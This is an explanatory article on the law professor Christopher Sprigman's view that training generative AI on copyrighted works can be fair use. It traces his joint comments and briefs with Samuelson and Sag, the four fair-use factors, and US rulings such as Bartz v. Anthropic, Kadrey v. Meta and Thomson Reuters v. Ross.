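# Christopher Sprigman's argument that training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use

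## Who Sprigman is, what he has said, and the law he applies

Christopher Jon Sprigman, a copyright scholar at New York University School of Law, is among the US law professors who argue that copying protected books, articles and pictures to train generative AI can be fair use. When it is, developers don't need the owners' permission and don't have to pay them. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or code after training on very large collections of existing work, much of it under copyright. By May 2025, dozens of lawsuits over this kind of training were pending in US courts. Authors, publishers and record companies say that developers are taking their work to build products that compete with it. Developers and their allies answer that nobody could license as much material as training needs, and that requiring developers to try would leave the field to a few rich companies.

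### Career and clients

Sprigman came to NYU in 2013 from the University of Virginia. He studies how legal rules affect innovation and the spread of new technologies, according to *Chris Sprigman*, a profile from the Engelberg Center, the NYU research centre he co-directs. He also teaches antitrust law. From 1999 to 2001 he was an appellate lawyer in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, where he worked on the government's case against Microsoft.

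In his best-known book, *The Knockoff Economy* (2012), he and the law professor Kal Raustiala argue that imitation sparks innovation. He also wrote a free copyright textbook with Jeanne Fromer. NYU Law's profile *Introducing Christopher Sprigman* describes him rushing out to photograph a Banksy street performance, which he admired as "trademark appropriation art" and planned to use in class. In 2015 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, named him Reporter for its Restatement of Copyright, a summary of the law for courts and practitioners.

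He also practises law at Lex Lumina, a firm he co-founded. His profile on its website, *Christopher J. Sprigman*, lists matters on both sides of copyright disputes. He defended Spotify against claims by owners of musical compositions that it had failed to get the necessary licences, and he represented the education company Great Minds in a copyright and trademark suit against the publisher John Wiley & Sons. The profile lists no case about AI training.

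Sprigman's firm, Lex Lumina, has had a large AI developer as a client, however. On 19 September 2023 it announced that Mark Lemley, a Stanford professor who had joined the firm that January, had filed a motion with outside co-counsel to dismiss most of *Kadrey v. Meta*. In that suit the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors accuse Meta of infringing their copyrights by training its language model LLaMA on their books. The announcement does not name Sprigman, but he was a partner at the firm that autumn, when he wrote to the government about the same practice. He had already written about the benefits of imitation in print more than ten years earlier.

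### Statements on AI training

In August 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, published a notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), asking for public comments as part of a federal study. In an update, *Extension for comments on copyright and artificial intelligence*, the Office moved the deadline for initial comments to 30 October, with a round of replies to follow. The Office received more than 10,000 comments. Sprigman signed one in each round, together with Pamela Samuelson of the University of California, Berkeley, and Matthew Sag of Emory University. The Office quotes both comments in its May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Because these comments are joint, their positions belong to all three scholars.

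Training collections often include pirated books or articles from behind paywalls, and groups representing copyright owners wanted courts to hold this against developers. The three professors replied that "context matters" and that courts should not make lawful access an absolute condition of fair use. They wrote that forbidding academic research on illegally compiled texts would generally not benefit copyright owners. They also described two arguments an owner could make, without saying that the owner would win. First, an owner has no right to charge for a fair use as such but does have a right to charge for access, so it might be considered harmful or unfair for a commercial developer to bypass the market for access without a compelling reason. Second, a developer who disregards robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator marks what automated crawlers should leave alone, could face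 an argument about market harm for doing so.

Sprigman returned to the subject in autumn 2026, when he and Samuelson filed an amicus brief (a brief from someone who is not a party to the case) in the consolidated copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), a Tech Policy Press guide to the filings, lists the brief as supporting neither party. On 6 November, Judge Sidney Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs.

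That listing does not show whether Samuelson and Sprigman have changed the views they published in 2023, because an amicus can decline to back a litigant and still make a legal argument that helps one. Hendrix gives the example of the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, which said that they advocated no outcome but argued that licences for AI training are workable, a position that favours the plaintiffs. Sag, who filed separately this time, is also listed as supporting neither party, although three years earlier he had told the Senate that training is usually fair use.

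### What copyright protects

US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to reproduce it, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare adaptations, which lawyers call derivative works. These rights cover expression, meaning the author's choice and arrangement of words, lines or notes, but not the facts and ideas it conveys. Anyone writing a rival to a historian's book may use the date she gives for a battle and her theory of why one side lost, but copying her paragraphs may infringe her copyright. An owner who sues for infringement must prove that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied original elements of the work.

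This distinction is the natural starting point for defending AI training, because a developer can argue that the model picks up only the part of a work that copyright never protected. Sag (2023) based his view on it in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He classed training as a non-expressive use, meaning copying that does not communicate the work's original expression to anyone as expression, and cited court rulings on search engines, plagiarism detection software and reverse engineering. The testimony is Sag's alone, though the three professors used the same term in their joint comment a few months later.

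### The four factors

A defendant who has copied protected expression can still win by showing fair use. Judges created the doctrine, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. Because it is a defence, the burden of proof falls on the copier. Section 107 requires a court to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
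2. the nature of the copied work;
3. how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

Courts weigh these factors together, case by case, rather than counting how many favor each side. For the purpose factor, the main question is whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a further purpose or has a different character from the original. This is a matter of degree, and the more transformative a use is, the less a commercial motive counts against it. Courts look at the specific use in dispute, so the same act of copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. This matters for AI because a developer may copy a novel to build a dataset, to train a general model, and later to answer a user's question about the novel.

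The nature of the work rarely decides a case. Novels, films and songs get more protection than factual articles or computer code, and unpublished work gets more than published work. Copying an entire work usually weighs against fair use, but courts have accepted it where a transformative purpose required it, and some have given more weight to how much the public could see than to how much the defendant copied in private.

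The Supreme Court has twice described the effect on the market as the most important of the four fair use factors, but it has also held that the factor's weight varies with the amount of harm and the strength of the other factors. Courts ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, which makes it harder for a developer to defend itself by arguing that one model did no visible damage to one book. Sales lost because people use a copy in place of the original plainly count as harm. Lawyers disagree about what else counts, and much of the dispute over AI is about that question.

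### Where training makes copies

Copying starts well before training. A developer gathers material, often by scraping, which means using software to download it from the web in bulk. Staff then move the files between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them into subsets, and nearly every step makes another copy. When the dataset is ready, the developer copies it again to storage fast enough to feed the training hardware. These datasets are very large. In 2022 Google researchers reported training a language model on more than 2 billion documents, including 4 million books.

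During training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. It estimates the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. The training program compares that estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

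The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it adjusts the weights slightly so that "people" becomes more likely after "There are few". Training on a Lemony Snicket sentence that starts "There are few sights sadder" makes "sights" more likely. After enough examples, the weights reflect how English sentences generally continue after those words. The professors mean this process when they write about abstractions and associations.

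The works pass through the computer's memory in batches. Whether these brief reproductions count as copies under copyright law depends on how long they last. One appeals court counted software that stayed in memory long enough for a technician to use it, while another did not count a video stream that a buffer held for no more than 1.2 seconds at a time. The question may matter little to AI developers, because the datasets they store are copies anyway.

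The finished weights are the harder problem. They are a long list of numbers, and usually no one can point to a book in them. But models sometimes memorise a training text or image, meaning that they retain it closely enough to reproduce it. How often this happens is still disputed. If a model produces a near-identical portrait from only the sitter's name, the picture must be in the weights in some form. The U.S. Copyright Office sees a strong argument that anyone who copies a model's weights also copies the works it has memorised. Two California rulings depended heavily on what the copyright owners had alleged. In *Kadrey*, a judge called the theory that Meta's models were themselves infringing adaptations "nonsensical", but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the models could output copies of their books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the court refused to dismiss a claim against a company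 that had only downloaded and used a model trained by someone else, because the artists had alleged that the model still contained protected elements of their work.

Sprigman and his co-authors acknowledge that AI developers copy protected works. In their initial comment, they wrote that "massive amounts of web scraping" generally come before training and leave developers with local copies of millions or billions of these works. Their case therefore depends on the copying being fair use.

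### The argument in outline

Sprigman, Samuelson and Sag argue that although a developer copies whole works, training derives abstractions and associations from them, which copyright does not cover. They write that using that knowledge to make new things is "not just transformative, it is highly transformative". In their view, complete copies are reasonable because they are an intermediate technical step in an analysis that does not deliver the author's original expression to a new audience, so the author's interest in communicating that expression is intact. They note that companies such as Reuters and Shutterstock have made deals with AI developers, but argue that the feasibility of direct licences depends on the kind of work and how concentrated the rights are, and that in many cases the cost of finding and bargaining with owners is likely to be high. The U.S. Copyright Office also cites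 their reply among the comments warning that a duty to license would entrench the largest companies. Nearly all of their argument depends on the claim about what a model takes from a work, and the Office disagreed with that claim, finding that training absorbs expression as well.

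## Why copying for training may count as transformative and non-expressive

Sprigman's claim that training takes patterns from a work, not its expression, builds on an idea that Sag has been developing since 2009. Hansen (2024), in *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses*, credits Sag with coining the term "non-expressive use". Sag (2024) argues in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* that copyright protects an author's control over how original expression reaches the public, and does not forbid copying as such. For example, courts judge whether two works are similar from an ordinary observer's point of view, and they generally don't base a finding of infringement on unpublished drafts. If nobody reads the copy a machine makes, and the resulting product contains little or none of the original expression, the author keeps that control. Sag presents this as a framework for assessing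 particular AI systems, and says he isn't trying to establish that generative AI is lawful.

Sprigman adopted the idea in the joint comments of 2023 and again in September 2025, when he signed the *Brief of Copyright Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant* (2025) with Edward Lee, Sag, Samuelson and Rebecca Tushnet. They filed it for Ross Intelligence, a start-up that Thomson Reuters had sued for using its material to train a legal search engine. The five cite Sag for the concept and mainly add a way to fit it into existing case law. Sag would prefer courts to treat transformative and non-expressive use as separate concepts, but the five call non-expressive uses "inherently transformative", which lets them rely on the test that the Supreme Court already applies.

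### The first three factors

Ross wanted software that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Each memo contained a question and four to six passages, labelled by how well they answered it. The writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries by Thomson Reuters' editors of the points of law in an opinion.

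The five professors assess the purpose of the use by tracing what Ross did with the copies. Ross fed the memos into a computer system where no human would read them. The model learned which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question, and users received quotations from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. The professors concede that showing users the headnotes would not have been transformative, because Thomson Reuters publishes them for the same purpose.

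The developer of a language model can make the same argument, because users usually get text that reproduces none of the novels the developer copied. But Ross's software only retrieved existing public-domain passages, while a language model generates new text, and critics of the argument focus on that difference.

On the second factor, Sprigman and his co-signatories could argue that headnotes have thin protection because they are factual and closely follow the judge's own words. That argument doesn't work for novels, but a defence based on *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) does. In that case, a federal appeals court allowed a company to copy student papers into a plagiarism checker. The court accepted that the papers might be highly creative but found that the use was unrelated to their creative elements. If that reasoning applies to AI, the second factor largely depends on the first.

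The professors make two arguments about the amount copied. First, they treat the whole Westlaw database as the copyrighted work, so the 2,243 headnotes at issue are a tiny part of it. That doesn't help a developer who copies entire books. Second, they argue that the amount need only be reasonable for the purpose, not strictly necessary. They cite a ruling that let an image search engine copy whole pictures because partial ones would have made it less useful. Here too, the argument works only if the court accepts the developer's purpose.

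### How far the precedents reach

Accolade, a video game company, copied the code of Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. It then released its own games to the public. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the copying was fair use. The ruling helps AI developers because Accolade copied entire programs in private to compete. But the court also rejected Accolade's argument that intermediate copying never infringes unless the final product resembles the original. Accolade took functional details from the code and supplied the creative content itself.

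In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries had pooled digital scans of their books so that people could search them and researchers could analyse them. A search of a copyrighted book showed which pages contained a word, but not the text. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals held that copying for search was fair use, and Sag reads the decision as also covering text mining and machine learning. That reading brings the argument closer to AI training, although the search gave the public information about the books rather than new writing of the kind generative AI produces.

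The same court went further in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), finding that Google's copying had a highly transformative purpose and was fair. Google had scanned millions of books, and it offered a search engine that displayed snippets of their text and a tool that charts how often writers used a word in different periods. The word-frequency tool may be the best analogy with training in any of these cases, because it draws on patterns across a whole collection and depends little on any single book. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a chart of word use can't substitute for a novel, and Google displayed only snippets and let owners opt out of that display.

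*Google v. Oracle* (2021) is a weaker precedent for non-expressive use. Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java platform, roughly 0.4 per cent of it, so that programmers who knew Java could write software for Android phones. The copied lines stayed in the product Google distributed, so they were not an intermediate copy. The Supreme Court found fair use, stressing that the code was functional and that Android gave programmers a new creative tool. Sprigman and his co-signatories cite the case for other points, including that courts should consider changes in technology and the public benefits of the copying.

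Judge Stephanos Bibas, who ruled against Ross in the trial court in February 2025, thought that *Sega* and similar cases did not extend beyond computer code. The five professors reply that the libraries copied books and iParadigms copied term papers. They are right that courts have accepted intermediate copying outside software, but none of these cases involved a system that generates text. In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, fifteen professors led by Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) supported Thomson Reuters and argued that *Sega* and *Oracle* should apply only to functional code.

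### Whether a generative model uses expression

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues that generative AI is the opposite of a non-expressive use because developers copy works to exploit their expressive content (Charlesworth 2025).

Two groups of professors filed opposing briefs on this question in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and Sprigman signed neither. Sag, Tushnet, Zahr Said and Jessica Silbey filed the *Amicus Brief of Intellectual Property Law Professors* (2025) on 31 March to defend Meta's position on training. Ten others, including Robert Brauneis of George Washington University, responded on 11 April with the *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors* (2025).

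Sag and his three co-signatories say that a court can't judge internal copying apart from the tool it helps create. If that tool produces new, non-infringing works, they think this serves copyright's aim of increasing knowledge. They take no position on whether any particular output infringes, and they disagree among themselves about AI's social harms and benefits.

The ten opposing professors draw on Brauneis's *Copyright and the Training of Humans and Machines* (2024) and define expression as an author's creative choices about which words to use and in what order. They argue that a language model learns exactly these choices. Meta could have taught a model English from books old enough to be out of copyright, but it wanted to capture how people write now.

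They also propose testing whether a tool would work just as well if the scanned pages held random letters. They say that Google Books or a plagiarism checker would, but that AI developers filter such pages out because their models need real writing. The contrast is effective for tools that only match strings of text. It works less well for HathiTrust's text mining or Google's word-frequency tool, since a researcher studying how English changed would learn nothing from random letters either.

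Hansen answers the broader objection by arguing that training produces a description of how words relate to one another within and across texts, and that these relationships are facts about the works. In his view, greater scale and complexity don't change the principle. He accepts that there are limits, and cites a publisher that lost a fair use case because its quiz book, built from details of the television series *Seinfeld*, repackaged the show to entertain the same viewers.

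Both sides compare models with people who learn from the way others write. Meta's opponents point out that people usually pay, directly or indirectly, for the books they learn from, and that learning has never excused an unauthorised copy. Someone who pirates a bookkeeping manual has infringed, even though they don't owe the author a share of every later salary. This is a good answer to anyone who defends training merely as learning, but it doesn't settle what a model takes from a book, because a person can depend on a novelist's skill without reproducing anything that copyright protects. A court that accepts the ten professors' definition of expression will probably reject Sprigman's argument, while one that looks for recognisable expression in what users receive may accept it.

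### The ruling and settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors in federal court in San Francisco, Judge William Alsup held on 23 June 2025 that Anthropic's use of millions of books to train its Claude models was fair use. He looked mainly at the result of the training and found the purpose transformative, "spectacularly so", because the models learned statistical relationships among texts in order to produce new ones. He distinguished Bibas's decision because Ross's software did not write new content. Alsup thus treated a model's ability to generate text as helping the developer's case, while Charlesworth counts it against the developer. The following month, Lee (2025) told a Senate committee that Alsup and the judge in *Kadrey* had been right about transformative purpose.

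Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic got the books. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and Alsup held that this change of format was fair use. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent central library, which he held was not fair use, leaving damages for a trial. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

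Sag and his co-signatories in *Kadrey* had argued that a developer need not start from a lawful copy. They relied on a case that Google won even though its image search made thumbnails from unauthorised copies. Sprigman and his co-authors had been more cautious in 2023, when they opposed only an absolute rule about access. Alsup also avoided an absolute rule, by treating the library as a separate use. His decision gave developers a strong precedent on training, but also a financial reason to buy the books they use.

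### What memorisation changes

Charlesworth also objects that models tend to generate infringing copies of works they were trained on. When they do, the works' expression reaches the user. She raises a related problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software copies material from online sources to help answer a question, such as one about an event that happened after training. The user may then read protected expression that comes from the new copy rather than from the model's weights.

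Sprigman and his co-signatories stress that Ross's outputs contained no headnotes, and they concede that the answer would be different if Ross had reproduced them. By the same reasoning, a language model's reproduction of pages from a novel would not count as a non-expressive use. It is less clear whether such outputs also make the training unfair. The Kadrey brief that Sag signed treats outputs and training separately, so a company could be liable for an output without being liable for having trained the model. This seems reasonable if such reproduction is rare, but if a product routinely supplies books to its users, it is hard to call the copying behind it merely intermediate.

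*Bartz* shows how a developer can win despite memorisation. Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that the models retained compressed copies of their books. But Anthropic used separate software to filter the models' inputs and outputs, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. The result might have been different if they had shown that one did. The ruling is also less helpful to companies that publish their models' weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters.

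Developers can also reduce the risk before training. Sag recommends removing duplicate texts, which makes a model less likely to fit particular examples too closely. In practice this requires a stored copy of the dataset, so the need to prevent copying in the output justifies some of the copying at the start. How well these measures work has to be judged from evidence about each system. The five professors accept this when they cite *Andersen*, in which the judge expected to look later at what an image generator could produce.

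### Transformative use after *Warhol* and *Ross*

*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) may be a problem for the fair use argument even when a model never reproduces its training data. Andy Warhol based a silkscreen of the musician Prince on a portrait by the photographer Lynn Goldsmith, and years later his foundation licensed the silkscreen to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith because both pictures were portraits of Prince used to illustrate magazine stories about him. Giving the photograph a new look or meaning was not enough to make that factor favour the foundation.

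The ten professors opposing Meta apply this to AI, arguing that the copying shares the objective of the copied works if a developer wants its model to produce text and pictures that compete with them. They cite Brauneis's finding that "stock" was the most common word, apart from articles and prepositions, in the captions of 400 million images used to train picture generators. Developers were training these tools on the kind of image the tools were most likely to replace, stock images.

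Sprigman and his co-signatories think that this reading confuses competition with substitution. Warhol's silkscreen closely resembled Goldsmith's photograph, a point the foundation did not contest in the Supreme Court, and the Court did not suggest that every rival picture of Prince was unfair. If selling a similar product were enough to defeat fair use, the rap group 2 Live Crew would have lost its case over a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", because it sold music just as the song's publisher did, and Google would have lost to Oracle. Sag similarly reads *Warhol* to mean that a new purpose matters because it makes the copy less likely to replace the original expression. He thinks this is why a parody needs no licence but the film *Rear Window* needed one for the short story behind it.

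The Third Circuit did not accept that argument for Ross, and upheld Bibas's decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the panel, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, because Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes.

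The decision covers 2,243 headnotes and does not bind the courts in New York and California that are hearing most of the cases against generative AI companies. The judges noted that Ross's software was not generative. Copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the ruling's reach in those cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) welcomes that prospect in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of fair use and of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect words when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

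Ross had a stronger claim to non-expressive use than a chatbot developer would, because its users never saw a headnote or any newly written text. Its loss is a serious setback for Sprigman's view that private copying with non-infringing outputs should normally be fair. However, Ross built its product to take Westlaw's customers, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has many uses that are unrelated to replacing any one book. A developer could therefore accept the Third Circuit's reasoning and still argue that its own purpose is different. That argument would be harder to make for a company that trained a model on romance novels to sell romance novels.

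## Whether training harms the market for the works copied

A developer who trains a model on a romance novel could cost its author money in three ways. Some readers might get the text of her book, or something very close to it, from the model instead of buying a copy (market substitution). Others might buy new AI-written romances that share only a genre with hers (market dilution). And the developer might have paid her for a training licence if the law had required one (harm to a licensing market). Lawyers disagree about which of these losses count under the fourth fair use factor.

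The size of the market harm depends on which losses count. Suppose a romance novelist earns $5 on each copy and loses 100 sales ($500) to outputs that reproduce her novel, 1,000 sales ($5,000) to new AI-written romances, and a $2,000 training fee.

| Loss (invented figures) | Amount | Substitution only | Judge Chhabria | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sales to outputs that reproduce the novel | $500 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
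| 1,000 sales to new AI-written romances | $5,000 | Does not count | Counts, with evidence | Counts, with evidence |
| Training fee | $2,000 | Does not count | Does not count | Counts if a licensing market exists or is likely |
| Most that can count | $7,500 | $500 | $5,500 | $7,500 |

The substitution-only column follows the position Sprigman signed on to in the Ross case. Vince Chhabria is the federal judge who decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. For this author, the only loss that everyone counts is also the smallest. A real court would not simply add up losses like this.

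### Sales lost to copies of the work

In the *Brief of Copyright Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*, Sprigman and his four co-signatories say a court should look for a competing substitute for the work's protected expression. Ross never offered headnotes to the public, so in their view it could not have reduced demand for them. They separate the market for headnotes from the market for Westlaw as a research service. Ross may have taken customers from Westlaw, but it did so using judges' own words, which nobody owns. The professors also say Ross benefited the public by bringing more competition to a legal research market that Thomson Reuters dominates.

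Under this reasoning, only the 100 sales count in the novelist's case. The Department of Justice would count even less. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September, argues that training alone reveals nothing to the public, so harm from later outputs is irrelevant to whether the training was fair. The novelist could still sue over outputs that copied her book, but her $500 would not count against the training itself.

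Sag agrees with most of the government's statement but finds this separation too categorical. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably writes new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He says it would be artificial to claim that those stories have no bearing on the copying behind them. His view also fits better with the brief that he and Sprigman signed, in which the professors relied on the fact that Ross's outputs contained no headnotes. If a court can count non-infringing outputs in a developer's favor, it should also be able to count infringing outputs against the developer.

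### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

The larger dispute is over the 1,000 sales. Chhabria addressed it in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* on 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta, and Chhabria ruled for the company on the training claim without a trial. He found that the training had a highly transformative purpose, so the authors needed good evidence of market harm. Their two main theories failed. They argued that Meta's model could reproduce passages from their books, but nobody had got it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. They also claimed lost licence fees, but Chhabria held that these do not count when the use is transformative.

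Chhabria thought dilution was a much better argument, but the authors had barely raised it and gave him no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books were hurting their sales, so Meta won on that record. He stressed that his ruling covered only these thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. In other cases, he wrote, developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for the right to use their work. Because Meta won, these remarks are dicta, comments that were unnecessary to the result and do not bind other courts.

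Chhabria started from the usual fair use case, in which a court compares one original with one later work. If the two aren't similar, the later work is unlikely to replace the original. A language model is different because training on the expression in copyrighted books enables it to produce an enormous number of works. Even if none of the new works resembles a particular novel, together they can take enough of its readers to weaken the incentive to write, which copyright exists to protect. Chhabria expected the effect to vary. People would still buy Agatha Christie's books, but large numbers of AI-written mysteries might keep them from discovering the next Agatha Christie. He appeared to accept that this kind of indirect harm had never made a difference in an earlier case.

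Alsup had rejected the same theory by comparing AI training with teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to competing works. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person can use a model to generate countless books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory a month earlier, in its May 2025 report. The Office acknowledged that the question was new but read the statute as covering any effect on the potential market, not only sales lost to copies. It concluded that the speed and scale of AI output pose a serious risk to the market for works of the same kind as those in the training data.

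The Ross brief cites Chhabria's opinion on transformative purpose and licence fees but never mentions dilution, so Sprigman's position on dilution requires some inference. The professors write that copyright encourages competing works that take only facts and other unprotected material from earlier ones. A new romance novel that copies no protected expression fits that description. Sag describes the Justice Department's rejection of dilution as consistent with the professors' brief.

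Two of Sprigman's co-signatories, Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet, have attacked dilution directly. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, Lee calls it a new and untested theory. He and Tushnet also filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (2026) in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic. They argue that the Constitution lets Congress give authors rights in "their respective Writings", and that a genre is not any author's writing. They also argue that penalising non-infringing songs because their makers used AI would violate the First Amendment.

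The Department of Justice objects that Chhabria's logic would also apply to human writers. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department argues that if her typing and her later books counted as a single use, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published.

Chhabria's answer about schoolchildren also applies to Didion, who could not flood a market by herself. The constitutional argument has a good reply too. Someone who writes a romance without copying protected expression never needs fair use, so counting dilution doesn't give anyone ownership of the genre. Dilution matters only once a developer has copied whole books and asks a court to excuse the copying. But the scale of AI output shows only that the loss may be large. Opponents of dilution object to the kind of loss, whatever its size, because copyright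 has never protected authors from competition as such.

Authors also have to prove causation. If the novelist would have lost the same 1,000 sales to a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright romances, the unlicensed copying did not cause her loss. She would need evidence that the copied books made the model a stronger competitor, which may be hard to get for one novel among millions. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls dilution a speculative collective harm that is a poor fit for individual rights. But he allows that what he calls "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

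### Lost licence fees

The standard objection to counting the $2,000 as harm is that the reasoning is circular. The novelist has lost a fee only if she had a right to charge one, and she had that right only if the training was not fair use, which is the question before the court. If every unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

In the Ross brief, Sprigman and his co-signatories argue that owners have no right to monopolise transformative markets. They also think a developer's willingness to pay proves little, since asking for a licence may simply be a good-faith way to avoid a lawsuit. The Supreme Court took that view of 2 Live Crew, who had asked to license "Oh, Pretty Woman" before releasing their parody without permission. Alsup and Chhabria both agreed with the professors on this point. Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)*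 (2026) gives examples of what the opposite rule could lead to, such as a micropayment for every quotation in an academic paper or an annual fee to practise sketching in an art museum.

After The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the law professor James Grimmelmann warned developers in Ars Technica that the newspaper might win, and that the prospect of licensing markets for training data could undermine fair use. They also pointed out that popular technology can still infringe, as the music service MP3.com did. Sag, in *A response to Lee and Grimmelmann*, agreed that the suit was serious but doubted that OpenAI would need to sign 100 million licences before training its next model. He noted that the Authors Guild had claimed lost licence fees in *HathiTrust* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, and lost both cases. He also advised developers to stop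 scraping sites whose owners didn't want it, which would help owners such as the Times sell access.

The Second Circuit's decision in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) helps copyright owners more. A scientist at the oil company had photocopied journal articles for his files. The court held that this was not fair use, partly because publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. The judges addressed the circularity problem by counting only fees from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Under that test, every training licence an AI company buys strengthens the owners' case. But the scientist copied the articles to read them, which is what publishers sell them for, and the court did not find his use transformative.

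*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is harder for developers to distinguish on that ground. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts around the clock and let subscribers search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the viewing service was somewhat transformative but still ruled against TVEyes, because customers were willing to pay for the clips and TVEyes had deprived Fox of that revenue. Lost fees can therefore count against a use even when its purpose is transformative. However, the subscribers were watching Fox's own footage, and Fox did not challenge the search function. Neither decision requires payment for copies that no person reads or watches.

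The market for training licences has grown quickly. Steven Peterson, an economist hired by Anthropic, told a court that a competitive market in licences for training advanced language models would be impracticable. Tech Policy Press' *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data Is Eroding Big Tech's 'Fair Use' Copyright Defense* reports that a robust market had emerged a year later. In the RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), record companies also argue that a workable market for music licences already exists and removes "the danger of circularity".

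Sag replies that the deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of the data that advanced models need. He thinks licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for songwriters through the collecting society ASCAP, but not for billions. He also argues that many deals are made to get access to material or avoid litigation, so they don't show a market for the right to train. In the *Amicus Brief of Intellectual Property Law Professors*, he and three colleagues quote Samuelson's view that no organisation can license every author's work. They add that a court rejected a class settlement over Google Books in 2011, partly because authors' interests differed too much.

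The U.S. Copyright Office took a position between the two sides. It concluded that lost licence fees count against the developer where licences are available or likely to be feasible. If the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there is no functioning market to harm, and the fourth factor may favour fair use. Whether the romance novelist's $2,000 counts as harm would then depend on whether publishers can realistically license novels like hers. A music company with a large catalogue would have a stronger claim than the owner of an obscure web page.

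The Office's approach follows *Texaco* closely, but it is still circular, since developers may be buying licences partly because they fear losing in court. The professors' argument has a similar weakness, because they can dismiss the licence fee only after showing that training is transformative. The argument therefore adds little for a judge who doubts that it is. In the Ross case, Thomson Reuters had begun to license headnotes for AI training, and according to an article in ProMarket, Bibas's decision depended on whether such a market existed.

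Both sides might accept a smaller claim of harm, that a developer who took the novel from a pirate site avoided paying for one copy. The price of that copy is far less than a $2,000 training fee. In 2023 Sprigman, Samuelson and Sag distinguished a fee for the use itself from a fee for access, and Sag repeats in his 2026 brief that lawful access may matter to the fourth factor.

### The OpenAI, *Concord* and *Mosaic* cases

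Several courts are considering these questions. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing in San Jose over 499 works, and Judge Eumi Lee scheduled a hearing on fair use for 15 July 2026. Ownership in music is concentrated, which makes the case a good test of the licensing argument. *In re Mosaic LLM* is a suit by book authors against Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML in San Francisco, where Judge Charles Breyer set a hearing for 30 October. The Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other trade groups asked to file a brief there opposing the defendants' motion for judgment without a trial.

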